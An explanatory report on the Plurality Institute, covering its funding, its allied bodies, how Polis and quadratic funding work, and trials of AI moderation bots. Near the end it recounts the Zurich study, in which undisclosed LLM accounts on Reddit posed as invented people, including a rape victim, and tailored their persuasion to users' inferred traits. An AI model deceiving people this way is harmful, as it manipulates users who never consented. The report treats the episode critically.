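# The Plurality Institute: research on plural technology and collective governance

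## What is the Plurality Institute, and who runs and funds it?

The Plurality Institute is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that connects people who study and build technology for cooperation between groups that differ in values, culture or identity. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, chairs it. It has no employees, and in 2024, the latest year with a public tax return, it spent just under $300,000. Several people involved also lead larger organizations with similar names and aims, so readers can easily mistake those organizations' work for the institute's.

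### Plurality and plural technology

The Plurality Institute uses the word "plurality" loosely. In early 2026 its home page called plurality both "an emerging field focused on human cooperation at scale" and a social movement. The idea behind both is that technology should help diverse groups cooperate without erasing their differences. In *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*, Weyl, Jain and colleagues describe their goal as a future in which technology supports trust and collaboration across social diversity, and respects personal identity and the context in which people communicate. *Plurality* is also the title of a book that Weyl wrote with an online community and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister.

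The Plurality Institute defines plural technologies as "online and offline systems that help diverse social groups thrive and cooperate" and gives three examples. Polis is an open-source tool that lets people vote on one another's short statements, groups participants by how they voted, and shows where the groups agree. Gitcoin is a funding platform that divides matching funds among projects by quadratic funding, a rule that gives more weight to the number of a project's donors than to the size of their donations. The Portals Policing Project used video booths built into shipping containers to let strangers in different American cities talk to each other about their experiences with the police.

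The definition is broad enough to include a voting tool, a funding formula and a video booth because it groups tools by their intended effect. To tell whether a tool qualifies, someone has to check whether the groups that used it cooperated better. The institute also makes the hopeful claim that digital technology can improve social institutions by more than it has so far corroded them.

The institute's stated mission has changed slightly. In its tax return for 2024, it said that it supports plural technologies to "amplify the power and value of human cognitive diversity". The mission on its Charity Navigator profile, which the institute manages itself, is plainer and more political. It now wants technologies that "upgrade democracy" and support cooperation at scale.

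### Founding and activities

Weyl and Rose Bloomin co-founded the institute. Its tax return, reproduced by the nonprofit database Siviq, gives 2022 as the year of formation, and NonprofitScan's *Plurality Institute* dates its tax exemption to February 2023. According to *Plurality Institute*, a profile on the nonprofit database Cause IQ, the institute filed only a Form 990-N for 2022, a brief notice that very small charities may file instead of a full return. Its later accounts imply that it began 2023 with no money.

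The institute calls itself a hub, which is a fair description, since it has no laboratory or salaried researchers. It advertises a three-day annual conference, symposia on single topics, online workshops, small grants, and news of other people's research and events. It wants to serve a network that spans computer science, political science, philosophy and sociology, and includes industry researchers, officials and people who work in peacekeeping.

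The early meetings took place in San Francisco, Berkeley and Cambridge, Massachusetts. In its tax returns, the institute describes "carefully selected groups of academics and international experts" who heard talks on current research and then split into discussion groups. The meetings were about how technology and new ways of organising, online or off, could connect groups with different values, cultures and identities. The Cause IQ profile, which is based on the 2023 return, includes this description, so all three places had probably hosted a meeting by the end of that year.

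Since then the institute has started to make things as well as convene people. Most of its home page in early 2026 is about projects: BridgingBot, an AI moderator for social media; the LLM Map, a catalogue of tools that came out of a workshop in February 2025; and OpenBallot, an app that lets voters compare recommendations from guides, friends and local experts for each item on their ballot.

### Who runs it

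An older version of the home page lists a team of six, whom the Plurality Institute also calls its steering committee:

- Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard who works on ethics and public policy.
- Rose Bloomin, the executive director, who earlier founded the company HandUp and was chief operating officer of SuperBetter Labs.
- James Evans, a professor at the University of Chicago, where he directs the Knowledge Lab and a master's programme in computational social science.
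- Michael Jordan, a professor of computer science and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley.
- Audrey Tang, a free-software programmer and Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.
- Glen Weyl, the chair.

A different group is legally responsible for the institute, and only Weyl and Rose Bloomin belong to both groups. The 2024 return lists five unpaid officers and directors, with their weekly hours: Weyl as chief executive (two hours), Malcolm Handley as secretary (one), David Bloomin as treasurer (three), Rose Bloomin as executive director (four) and Lisa Schirch as director (five). Cause IQ's list of officers from a year earlier does not include Schirch or Rose Bloomin. The institute also reported that it had no independent audit and no conflict-of-interest policy.

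That return is the best available evidence of who runs the institute now. The early 2026 home page names nobody, so it is unclear whether Allen, Evans, Jordan and Tang are still on the steering committee or what the committee does. Five volunteers working a combined fifteen hours a week could do only a small part of the work of running conferences and building software, and the accounts suggest who did the rest.

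### Money

The institute took in about twice as much money in 2024 as in 2023, and in both years it saved more than it spent. The figures for both years come from its 2024 return on Siviq.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $332,715 | $659,005 |
| Investment income | $2,520 | $7,674 |
| Total revenue | $335,235 | $666,679 |
| Spending | $88,710 | $299,478 |
| Surplus | $246,525 | $367,201 |
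| Cash at year end | $246,525 | $613,726 |

With no debts, the institute ended 2024 with enough cash for about two more years at that year's rate of spending.

The institute paid contractors $237,485 in "contract and professional fees", or 79% of its total spending. It does not name them, but it reported that none received more than $100,000, so there were at least three. Conferences, travel and other event expenses came to about $32,700, which is very little for a body whose main public purpose is to bring people together, though hosts or sponsors may have covered some of the cost.

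The Plurality Institute advertises "micro-grants" for early prototypes and experimental ideas, which it awards in conjunction with its workshops. Yet it reported no grants paid in 2024, and its 2023 total leaves no room for any either. The workshop behind the LLM Map took place in February 2025, so any grants tied to it would appear in the 2025 return. The institute may also have recorded small awards as contract fees. The 2025 return would help settle this, but the latest one on Siviq is for 2024.

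US charities may leave donors' names out of the public copy of their tax returns, and the institute does so. Some of its donors can be identified from funders' own disclosures. The largest grant identified this way appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much work on AI risk, and in 2025 it recommended that he give the institute $100,000 in general support. Of that, $90,000 was an advance the fund had already awarded as a "speculation grant". Only one of the fund's three panels of evaluators, the Freedom Track, recommended any money for the institute. The fund says its procedure favours proposals that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grant is not evidence of wide agreement among the evaluators.

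RadicalxChange, an older foundation of Weyl's, gave the institute $44,700 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Radicalxchange Foundation*. Impala's *Plurality Institute* also lists the Foresight Institute and the American Online Giving Foundation as funders, without amounts. It dates all three funders' grants to 2025, which may be wrong, since the RadicalxChange grant on record is from 2023. Impala also lists biology as the institute's research field, apparently because the institute's official category code is the one for biological research. The institute credits Jigsaw, Google.org, Harvard and UC Berkeley with supporting BridgingBot, but does not say how much of that support was money.

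It is unclear who provided most of the Plurality Institute's early funding. The institute received $991,721 in contributions over 2023 and 2024. The RadicalxChange grant, the only gift from those years for which both the donor and the amount are known, made up less than 5% of that total.

### RadicalxChange and the other allied bodies

Four other organisations work on the same ideas, and an outsider will easily mix them up with the institute.

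RadicalxChange is the oldest. Weyl founded it in 2018, after he and the legal scholar Eric Posner published *Radical Markets*, a book of proposals for redesigning markets and voting. RadicalxChange publishes research too, but it spends more effort on putting ideas into practice. It has built an open-source voting tool, worked with the Colorado legislature and tried out shared ownership of art, and it runs a network of local chapters. Its 2024 return, also on Siviq, shows revenue of $1.86 million, spending of $2.36 million (almost eight times the institute's), and a paid executive director and chief operating officer.

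The institute and RadicalxChange share leaders. In 2024 Weyl, Allen and Tang all sat on RadicalxChange's board, and all three appear on the institute's steering committee. Weyl is unpaid at both; Siviq's *Glen Weyl* lists him on RadicalxChange's returns from 2019 and on the institute's from 2023. The shared board members also seem to have shaped the ideas. In RadicalxChange's *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl says he has learned more since *Radical Markets* from his fellow board members Allen, Tang and Christopher Kulendran Thomas than from anyone else, and he hopes the essay will help start "a coherent Plurality agenda for technology". By 2026 RadicalxChange named Weyl, Tang, Kulendran Thomas, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt as board members, and did not mention Allen.

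Weyl founded and leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a research group inside Microsoft. His biography on the institute's older page calls it the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory, the group's other name. Weyl and colleagues announced the group as GPT-4 was coming into use, arguing that society would need new social and organisational arrangements to keep up with such models. They listed the institute as an outside partner, along with Harvard's ethics centre, a Berkeley research centre, the Collective Intelligence Project and several companies. They also planned to run the *Plurality* book on governance systems that the institute and the Collective Intelligence Project had developed. The group's work now ranges from a market for AI training data to tools for religious communities. Unlike the institute, the group can draw on Microsoft's researchers, and what they produce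 is Microsoft's work even when Weyl's name is on it.

On the same day, Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics launched GETTING-Plurality, a research network that Allen leads. GETTING stands for "Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance". According to Harvard Gazette's *Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics launches research network*, the network brings together researchers from across the university to study how to govern and use new technology in support of democracy and other public goods. Its subject is close to the institute's, but it is a university programme for Harvard academics. Allen is the main link between the two.

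The Collective Intelligence Project has the loosest personal connection to the institute. Its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, are not officers of the institute or members of its steering committee. Ford Foundation's grant record, *RadicalXChange Foundation LTD*, describes the project as an effort to pilot ways of designing institutions and governing new technology in the public interest. The project and the institute are connected through RadicalxChange, which funded both and received grants meant for the project. Ford approved $100,000 for the project in June 2023 and paid it to RadicalxChange. The investor Omidyar Network sent another $125,000 the same way, partly for public consultations on AI. According to Cause IQ, RadicalxChange granted the project $645,391 in 2023, about fourteen times what it gave the institute.

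### "Home of the movement"

In 2026 RadicalxChange began to present itself as "now the home of the movement that Plurality extended". It seems to be claiming leadership of the wider movement, which it can plausibly do as the older organisation with the bigger budget, but it probably has not absorbed the institute. "Plurality" here most likely means the book, since RadicalxChange elsewhere on its site traces its origins to the ideas in *Radical Markets* and *Plurality*, and the second book could naturally be said to have widened a movement that the first one started. Neither organisation has announced a merger on its home page. They have separate tax registrations, and Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* page listed them as two separate collaborators in November 2026. The institute also makes a narrower claim for itself, as a hub for the plurality *research* community.

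There is limited evidence that the institute is still active. NonprofitScan lists it as an active charity, Impala still showed it as tax-exempt in May 2026, and its self-managed Charity Navigator profile was up in July. These listings establish that the institute exists, but they provide less information about its current work. As of February 2026, the events calendar on its home page had three dated entries for the spring, all for events run by other organisations: an academic conference on pluralism in Boston, a privacy professionals' summit in Washington and the Code for America Summit in Chicago. A fourth entry, for a conference on digital peacebuilding, still had zeros in place of a date.

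## How do the technologies it calls plural work, and what have they achieved?

### The book

In *Plurality* (2024), Weyl and Tang, writing with dozens of contributors, argue that technology and democracy now work against each other. They say digital tools strengthen authoritarian surveillance and weaken democratic institutions, while democracies respond with restrictive rules and a cautious public sector. They blame investment choices, chiefly the money put into AI meant to automate society and into speculative cryptocurrency. They would rather fund tools for collaboration, and they point to Taiwan, Estonia, Colorado and the community around the cryptocurrency network Ethereum as early examples.

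Weyl and Tang wrote the book in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. They take no royalties, and anyone may copy or change the text. According to Microsoft Research, contributors governed the project with software called GitRules, and the book became a best-seller in Japan.

The book's most distinctive idea is that a voting rule should consider the ties between people as well as the people themselves. Buterin (2024) explains in his review, *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, that Weyl and Tang base this on the sociologist Georg Simmel's view that each person is the meeting point of many groups, such as a workplace, a congregation and a sports club. Ten thousand voters who decide independently mostly cancel one another out, so their combined influence is only about that of 100 people who always vote together. To correct for this, a bloc of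 N like-minded voters should get roughly √N votes. Polis applies a related idea to opinions, and the later forms of quadratic funding apply one to money.

Buterin is a friendly reader who helped invent quadratic funding and contributed to the book, but he finds that the word "Plurality" covers ideas with little connection to one another. For example, a person can want voting rules that discount blocs and also believe that great art needs a single author. He also finds the book's goals tame. They include a 10% rise in economic output and two more decades of human life, which other readers may well think too bold for tools with so short a record. His most serious objection is that the book describes the gain from combining more diverse ideas but doesn't distinguish better ideas from worse ones, even though a statement can win support from every side and still be false. Buterin suggests adding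 prediction markets, in which people who bet on wrong forecasts lose money. Weyl and Tang discussed the review with him before he published it, but they do not seem to have replied in print.

### How Polis works

Work on Polis began in 2012. According to Participedia, its makers released the code as open source in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports that Polis has hosted thousands of conversations.

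An organiser starts a conversation with an open question and can add a few initial statements. Participants see one another's statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's, which makes it hard to take the discussion off topic.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out what the software does with the votes:

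1. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where someone never saw a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, using a standard statistical method called principal components analysis. People who vote alike end up close together.
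3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that gives the most compact and best separated ones.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together. Organisers can then rank the statements by this product.

The software uses only the votes and never analyses the text, so it works in any language.

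The multiplication makes Polis a bridging tool. Suppose a conversation has a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

In an ordinary poll A wins easily, with 76 supporters to B's 60. By the Polis score B wins by two to one, because a low figure in any group drags down the whole product. (The real formula nudges each share towards one half, so that a handful of votes cannot produce an extreme score. That changes the products to 0.20 and 0.35 and leaves the order the same.)

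In this calculation, the group of 20 counts as much as the group of 80. This protects minorities, but it also gives a small organised faction close to a veto if its members vote differently enough from others to form their own group. The score measures how widely people agree with a statement but not how much they care about it, so a bland statement can outrank an important one. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at setting priorities, and they planned to let participants mark statements as important.

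Polis also depends on its moderators, who remove statements that are off topic, unclear or repetitive. *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) reports that moderators removed 289 of 896 statements in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and 294 of 752 across a set of conversations in New Zealand. Many of these removals were probably harmless, but moderators who can delete a third of the statements have a good deal of power over what the group appears to agree on.

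The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users attach corrections to posts. It favours notes that get high ratings from people who disagree about most other notes.

### vTaiwan and the Uber case

Polis had its first large test in national policy in Taiwan in 2015. Programmers and activists from a group called g0v ("gov zero") were running vTaiwan, a public consultation process set up after Sunflower Movement protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014. They used Polis to ask how the country should treat Uber. They invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers directly and recruited others through social media, including paid Facebook advertisements.

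Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast too few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants split into two groups, one for Uber and one against, but both groups put safety first and wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. One of the most popular statements was that the government should use Uber's arrival to raise the standard of ordinary taxis.

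In the Uber case, agreement depended heavily on how a statement was worded. The anti-Uber group tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but it accepted that taxi services could improve. A pollster with a fixed list of questions might have asked only about manners and reported a deadlock, which is a strong argument for letting participants write the statements.

The case is weaker evidence that Polis changes minds. The agreement recorded in the votes may have existed all along. Deliberation normally involves exchanging reasons, but people cannot reply to one another on Polis. In vTaiwan, that exchange came later, in face-to-face meetings. The map was also rough. Its two dimensions captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in the votes, so it could have failed to show a group that differed on some other question.

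Weyl and Tang write that the government implemented the consensus, which is broadly right but simplified. In 2016, Taiwan's transport ministry created a new category of taxi that passengers could book by app. Uber nevertheless suspended its service in February 2017, after fines for unlicensed operators rose steeply, and returned that April by working with licensed car-rental companies. The consultation probably helped shape the rules, but the fines seem to have been a major reason Uber accepted them.

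vTaiwan has also dealt with Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. Weyl and Tang credit the process with settling "dozens of controversial problems". An independent count would be worth more, especially one that separated the issues people discussed from the laws that changed as a result.

Critics complain that vTaiwan's results never bound the government and that use of the platform faded after its early successes. Small and colleagues, who make Polis, partly concede the first point, quoting an earlier assessment that the "key difficulty" is turning opinions gathered this way into policy and law. They answer that Polis is meant to produce a map of opinion for use in later stages of decision-making. This seems reasonable, because 1,238 volunteers, many with a direct stake in the outcome, should not be able to bind a whole country. But it also means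 that the tool's influence depends on how willing officials are to act on its results.

They respond to the decline in use by saying that Polis moved to Join, vTaiwan's successor, to which they say half of Taiwan's citizens subscribe. The move gave Polis a much larger potential audience, but the subscription figure does not measure how many subscribers take part in Polis conversations or how often those conversations change a decision.

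### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

Quadratic voting, which RadicalxChange promotes, gives each voter a budget of credits. Casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit and three votes take 9. Since each extra vote takes more credits than the last, voters have a reason to save their credits for the issues they care about most.

Quadratic funding applies the same mathematics to donations. A sponsor provides a pool of money, members of the public give to the projects they like, and the sponsor tops up each project's gifts by a formula. The project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

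Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If a hundred people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project gets the square of that, $10,000. The sponsor pays $9,900 of it. If one person gives the same $100 total, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100, with nothing from the sponsor.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) designed the rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* to solve the free-rider problem. If a park that many people enjoy relies on ordinary donations, a selfish person stops giving once another dollar for the park brings them less than a dollar of personal benefit. They ignore the benefit to everyone else, so the park gets too little money.

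Under the quadratic rule, an extra dollar from donor i raises the park's total by S/√cᵢ dollars, where cᵢ is that donor's gift and S is the sum of the square roots of all the gifts. This is more than a dollar whenever anyone else has given. Donor i keeps giving until one more dollar of park funding is worth √cᵢ/S dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all the donors, so the last dollar spent on the park brings the group one dollar of benefit, which is the efficient place to stop.

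The proof needs strong assumptions. Donors must be selfish and act independently, and someone must pay for the match, however large it gets. Buterin and colleagues also assume that the organiser can tell participants apart.

### Fake accounts and friends

That last assumption often fails online. Someone with $100 can open a hundred accounts and give $1 from each, and the project will collect the same $10,000 as one with a hundred real supporters. If the donor owns the project, they make a profit of $9,900. Security researchers call this use of fake accounts a Sybil attack.

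Real people can cheat as well. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyses two project owners who agree to back each other. If each has $100 and puts half into each project, both projects receive (√50 + √50)², or $200, and both owners double their money. If one of them breaks the deal, the other loses $50, so the scheme needs some trust, which friends and colleagues tend to have.

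Quadratic voting has the same weakness. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two voters who each care about a different project can raise their voting power by about 41% (a factor of √2) if they split their votes between both projects. Fake accounts do far more damage. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replays past votes in five crypto organisations whose members vote with tokens. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would need about $300 million to match the honest voters if each token carried one vote. Under quadratic voting, which is meant to limit the power of the rich, $74,900 spread over many accounts would be enough if there were no identity checks. The same amount in a single account would buy less than half a percent of the power needed.

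Gitcoin, the main user of quadratic funding, has several defences against fraud. It vets projects by hand and fixes the matching pool in advance, usually at $50,000 to $200,000 a round, then scales every match up or down to fit. The fixed pool protects the sponsor, but a fraudulent project can still take money from the others. If two projects shared a $10,000 pool, one with a hundred real $1 donors and the other with a hundred fake ones, each would get $5,000. Most rounds therefore also cap the share of the pool that one project can take, and one round in October 2025 set the limit at $15,000 out of $100,000. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) also describes Gitcoin Passport, an identity check that makes fake accounts more expensive by asking donors to link social media accounts and pay in tokens.

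None of this stops real people from coordinating, which the formula rewards. The match equals the sum of √(cᵢ × cⱼ) over every ordered pair of different donors, where cᵢ and cⱼ are their contributions. A hundred donors of $1 make 9,900 such pairs, and each pair adds $1, which gives the $9,900. The formula pays as much for two accounts with one owner as for two strangers. Later designs still sum over pairs but pay less for pairs of donors who appear connected.

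In Buterin's version, each pair of donors has a fixed budget, and the more projects they both support, the less their agreement adds to each project. A hundred accounts under one owner would overlap completely and get the lowest weight. Buterin admits that this is only a partial fix, since the amount an attacker can take still grows with the square of the number of accounts.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the original quadratic funding rule overfunds projects when donors care about one another. If a donor gives partly for a friend's sake, the friend's benefit is counted twice, and with a fixed matching pool the extra money comes out of other projects' shares. Their alternative, connection-oriented quadratic funding, compares pairs of groups instead of pairs of people. Two groups can add to a project's match only if the project has a donor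 from each group who doesn't belong to the other.

Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so the designers treated the supporters of each project as a group. A hundred fake accounts that give only to one project earn it no match, because they belong to no other groups that would set them apart. A patient attacker could presumably get around this by having the accounts make small, varied gifts to other projects. The rule also affects honest donors. One of the volunteers who manage Gitcoin's rounds complained that people who independently reach the same good judgement "start getting penalized".

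### What happened at Gitcoin

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight of these managers, none of them Gitcoin employees. Six said the original rule favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". Donors had no time to read every description, so they gave to projects they recognised, and marketing could pay better than building something useful. All eight thought the new rule distributed money better, but four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a small gift no longer guaranteed a larger match and advertising brought in less money.

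Of the 38 rounds that Gitcoin hosted after introducing the new rule in late 2023, 32 used it or a blend of the old and new rules, and these gave out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. This is good evidence that managers preferred the new rule. It is less clear whether it picked better projects, because there were few interviews and the rule's designers ran the study. In their simulations the rule raised welfare, but the simulations modelled 25 people deciding on a single project with unlimited matching money, which is quite different from a real round.

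Gitcoin's *Reflecting on 2024* reports 141,500 donors, 729,300 donations and 1,743 funded grantees for that year. In its twenty-third series of grants, by Gitcoin's count, 9,991 donors gave just over $95,000 to 235 open-source projects in the quadratic rounds. That is less than $10 each on average, so quadratic funding seems to attract people with small sums to give.

The next series, in October 2025, had far fewer donors. Gitcoin handed its open-source quadratic funding rounds to another platform, Giveth. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports that 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 projects and that their donations directed $300,000 in matching funds, about $8 for every dollar given. The change of platform and the shorter list of projects may explain much of the drop.

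By then Gitcoin had stopped relying on quadratic funding alone. The same series gave out over $1.8 million, by Gitcoin's account, using six methods. The others included retroactive funding, which rewards projects for work already done, and a form of private voting.

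## What has the institute built and tested with AI?

The institute has built one AI system, a social media moderator called BridgingBot. It has also catalogued other people's AI tools and incubated a voter-guide app that does not appear to use AI. It reports a randomized controlled trial of BridgingBot, but no results seem to be public. In experiments, other teams have found evidence that AI can improve a discussion while it lasts, but little evidence that people behave better afterwards.

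### BridgingBot

The Plurality Institute's home page, *We're a hub for the plurality research community*, described BridgingBot in early 2026 as an "LLM-powered social media moderator" for healthier and more constructive discussion. Its supporters include Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Rose Bloomin and Jeff Fossett spoke for the institute and Harvard at a showcase of AI tools on 27 February 2025. The institute's programme, *LLMs & Public Discourse*, lists speakers without their topics, but the two very probably spoke about BridgingBot.

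Judging by its name, the bot looks for common ground between two sides of an argument, like the bridging tools described earlier, and leaves deleting posts to others. The institute doesn't explain on its home page how the bot picks a thread, what it writes there, or whether a human moderator approves its messages first. The institute also announces the "full open-sourcing" of the code and methods. Reading the code would probably answer most of these questions, since it should contain the selection rules and the instructions to the model, but the institute doesn't say on the home page where to find it.

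The trial is just as hard to judge. The institute says that its work "includes" a randomized controlled trial, which could be finished or still running. It doesn't name the platform or report the sample size, outcome measure or results. The announcement suggests that the institute takes testing seriously, but it gives no evidence on whether the bot works.

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) divides a mediating LLM's work into judgment, which is assessing how fair and how heated a conversation is, and steering, which is writing messages to calm the participants. The researchers tested models on a large set of Reddit conversations and found that those accessed through a company's interface did both tasks better than open-source ones. Part of the test used simulated users, so that part can't show whether real angry people would listen.

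### Better conversations

The best-known early experiment, run by Lisa Argyle, Christopher Bail and colleagues in 2023, paired people who disagreed about gun control to talk online. Before someone sent a message, an AI assistant suggested more constructive wording, as Bail explains in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023). People rated these conversations as better and showed more "democratic reciprocity", which roughly means respect for an opponent's right to hold and argue a view.

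The participants' political opinions did not change, and a follow-up survey nearly three months later apparently found no lasting effect, according to The Decoder. The assistant was meant to help people feel understood, so this isn't really a failure. However, the participants were paid, and the researchers suggested longer, unpaid conversations between friends or relatives as the next step.

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) built a later bot, ArgumentBot, which joined group discussions to supply arguments the group had missed. They surveyed 66 European experts and drew up a list of arguments about using AI in healthcare. Groups of four or five strangers then discussed the subject in a chatroom for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted one of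 the missing arguments, chosen at random, as a question beginning "Have you considered".

The first trial had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611. Vuk and colleagues varied how the bot appeared to the group and counted the distinct arguments each group made.

| How the bot appeared | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
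| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

Groups with the bot made between 0.8 and 2.0 more arguments on average. Some of this gain may come from people answering the bot, because it supplied three arguments per discussion and the researchers wanted to credit people for responding to arguments as well as raising them. The result was also less consistent when Vuk and colleagues counted arguments per person. By that measure, the bot had a clear effect as a moderator in both trials, but as an ordinary participant only in the first.

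The bot did not even out how much each person talked, and some people liked the discussions less. In the second trial, participants in all four bot conditions felt they had less opportunity to contribute than people in groups without a bot. In three of the four, they also rated the discussion as less representative of different views. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Perhaps a moderator that keeps pointing out missing arguments makes a discussion feel incomplete, even while broadening it.

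### Behaviour afterwards

BridgingBot probably has more in common with the Reddit bot described in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2019 and April 2020, that bot looked for personal insults in public threads and replied to them. The researchers wrote its 35 replies by hand rather than with an LLM, in seven styles that included apologies, appreciation, scolding and memes. A typical appreciative reply was "We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language".

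The researchers found it hard to pick the right thread. In a test where half the comments were insults, 88% of the comments their model flagged were insults, but it missed 40% of the insults. Insults are much rarer in ordinary discussion, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged comments there. To reduce them, the researchers added a grammatical rule that the insult must be aimed at "you". After a manual pilot, they also kept the bot out of communities about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights, where they thought it would be unwelcome.

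Just under 3,000 people who had posted an insult got a reply, and about 21,000 did not. The replies did not make people less likely to insult someone in the following week. The control group averaged 1.14 insults that week, and the seven reply groups averaged between 1.17 and 1.28. After adjusting for past behaviour, the researchers found that people who had often insulted others before posted fewer insults after a reply, but insults did not fall as a share of their comments.

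Hemphill and colleagues conclude that automated replies can reduce the rate of insults and that appreciative replies work best. Their overall results don't support the first claim. The second is based on only 269 people who got an appreciative reply, and on one measure these people were more likely to insult someone again.

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better chatbot would do more than a stock reply, using private conversations in seven large Reddit communities. When a community removed a comment and a separate classifier also rated it as toxic, the researchers invited its author to talk to a chatbot. The 893 people who agreed were randomly assigned to a conversation or the control group.

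In the first round, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Some chatbots told stories to make their point, and others cited the community's rules. Many people found this condescending. Hostility appeared in 29% of the conversations, and self-reflection in only 12%. In the second round, the chatbots opened with broader questions, such as whether people had done anything online that they were not proud of. Hostility fell to 11% and self-reflection rose to 34%. But the gentler approach drew fewer people, with only 9% of those invited taking part, compared with 20% in the first round.

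Some participants thanked the bot or promised to do better. But over the four weeks after the removed comment, Foote and colleagues found no significant difference from the control group in average toxicity, the share of toxic comments, or whether moderators removed anything else. The fieldwork ended in April 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models might do better, but the older ones already held good conversations without a detectable effect on later behavior.

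Foote and colleagues offer several explanations. People may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have meant it and failed to follow through. Many already knew that their behaviour was wrong, so they did not need to be made aware of it. The explanation they call "compelling" is that the good conversations were with people who had little room to improve. Participants with more toxic records were more likely to be hostile to the bot, while those who reflected may rarely have offended.

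The conversations were also short, with three messages or fewer from each side in half of them. People who write something vicious are often reacting to someone else, and an earlier pleasant conversation with a chatbot does not remove that provocation.

BridgingBot could still be worthwhile without changing anyone lastingly, just as the rephrasing assistant improves the message someone is about to send without changing the sender. It might calm the thread it enters, which would help the people arguing and the many more who only read. A trial that counted insults a week later would not detect this benefit, and asking people how the conversation felt would not show whether they behaved any differently. The institute's choice of outcome will therefore matter a great deal when it publishes.

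### Consent and disclosure

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been running AI accounts there for months. The Plurality Institute had no part in the study. The accounts broke the forum's rules by posting more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an LLM wrote them. Some claimed invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used an LLM to guess people's age, gender and politics from their past posts, so that the bots could tailor their arguments.

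The researchers replied that they could test persuasion realistically only if people did not know about the AI. Reddit banned the accounts, the university issued a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

Their defence has some merit, because people who know they are in an experiment may act differently. But the ArgumentBot trials suggest that disclosing a bot may not weaken its effect much. The bot raised the number of arguments per person by 0.23 standard deviations when labelled a moderator and by 0.15 when labelled an AI moderator. The difference was not statistically significant, though it could still be real. The result also may not apply to bots that try to change people's minds, which is harder than offering a missing argument. Even so, researchers who want to hide their bots should have to show why they must.

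Asking moderators for permission lets a community refuse an experiment or set limits on it, and many do refuse. Foote and colleagues contacted the moderators of 58 communities and ended up working with seven. Because moderators can't consent on behalf of each member, the team also asked the individuals. This was more respectful, but only 12% of those invited took part, and the results may not hold for the rest.

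Hemphill and colleagues posted only in communities that did not explicitly forbid bots, but their accounts had ordinary usernames and a history of comments written by the research team. Many people who got a reply probably thought it came from a person.

A bot that posts in public threads can't easily ask every participant for consent first. In practice, the most one can expect is probably moderators' permission and a visible label. The institute's home page does not mention whether BridgingBot had either.

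Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, also want bots to carry labels. Their paper, which the journal *Collective Intelligence* published in 2026, draws on input from more than 70 civil society experts and technologists. It considers four uses of LLMs:

- Collective dialogue systems, which gather and summarise the views of large groups, as Polis does.
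- Bridging systems, such as Community Notes on X.
- Community moderation, in which members of a community set and apply its rules with help from AI.
- Proof-of-humanity systems, which let people show that they are not bots.

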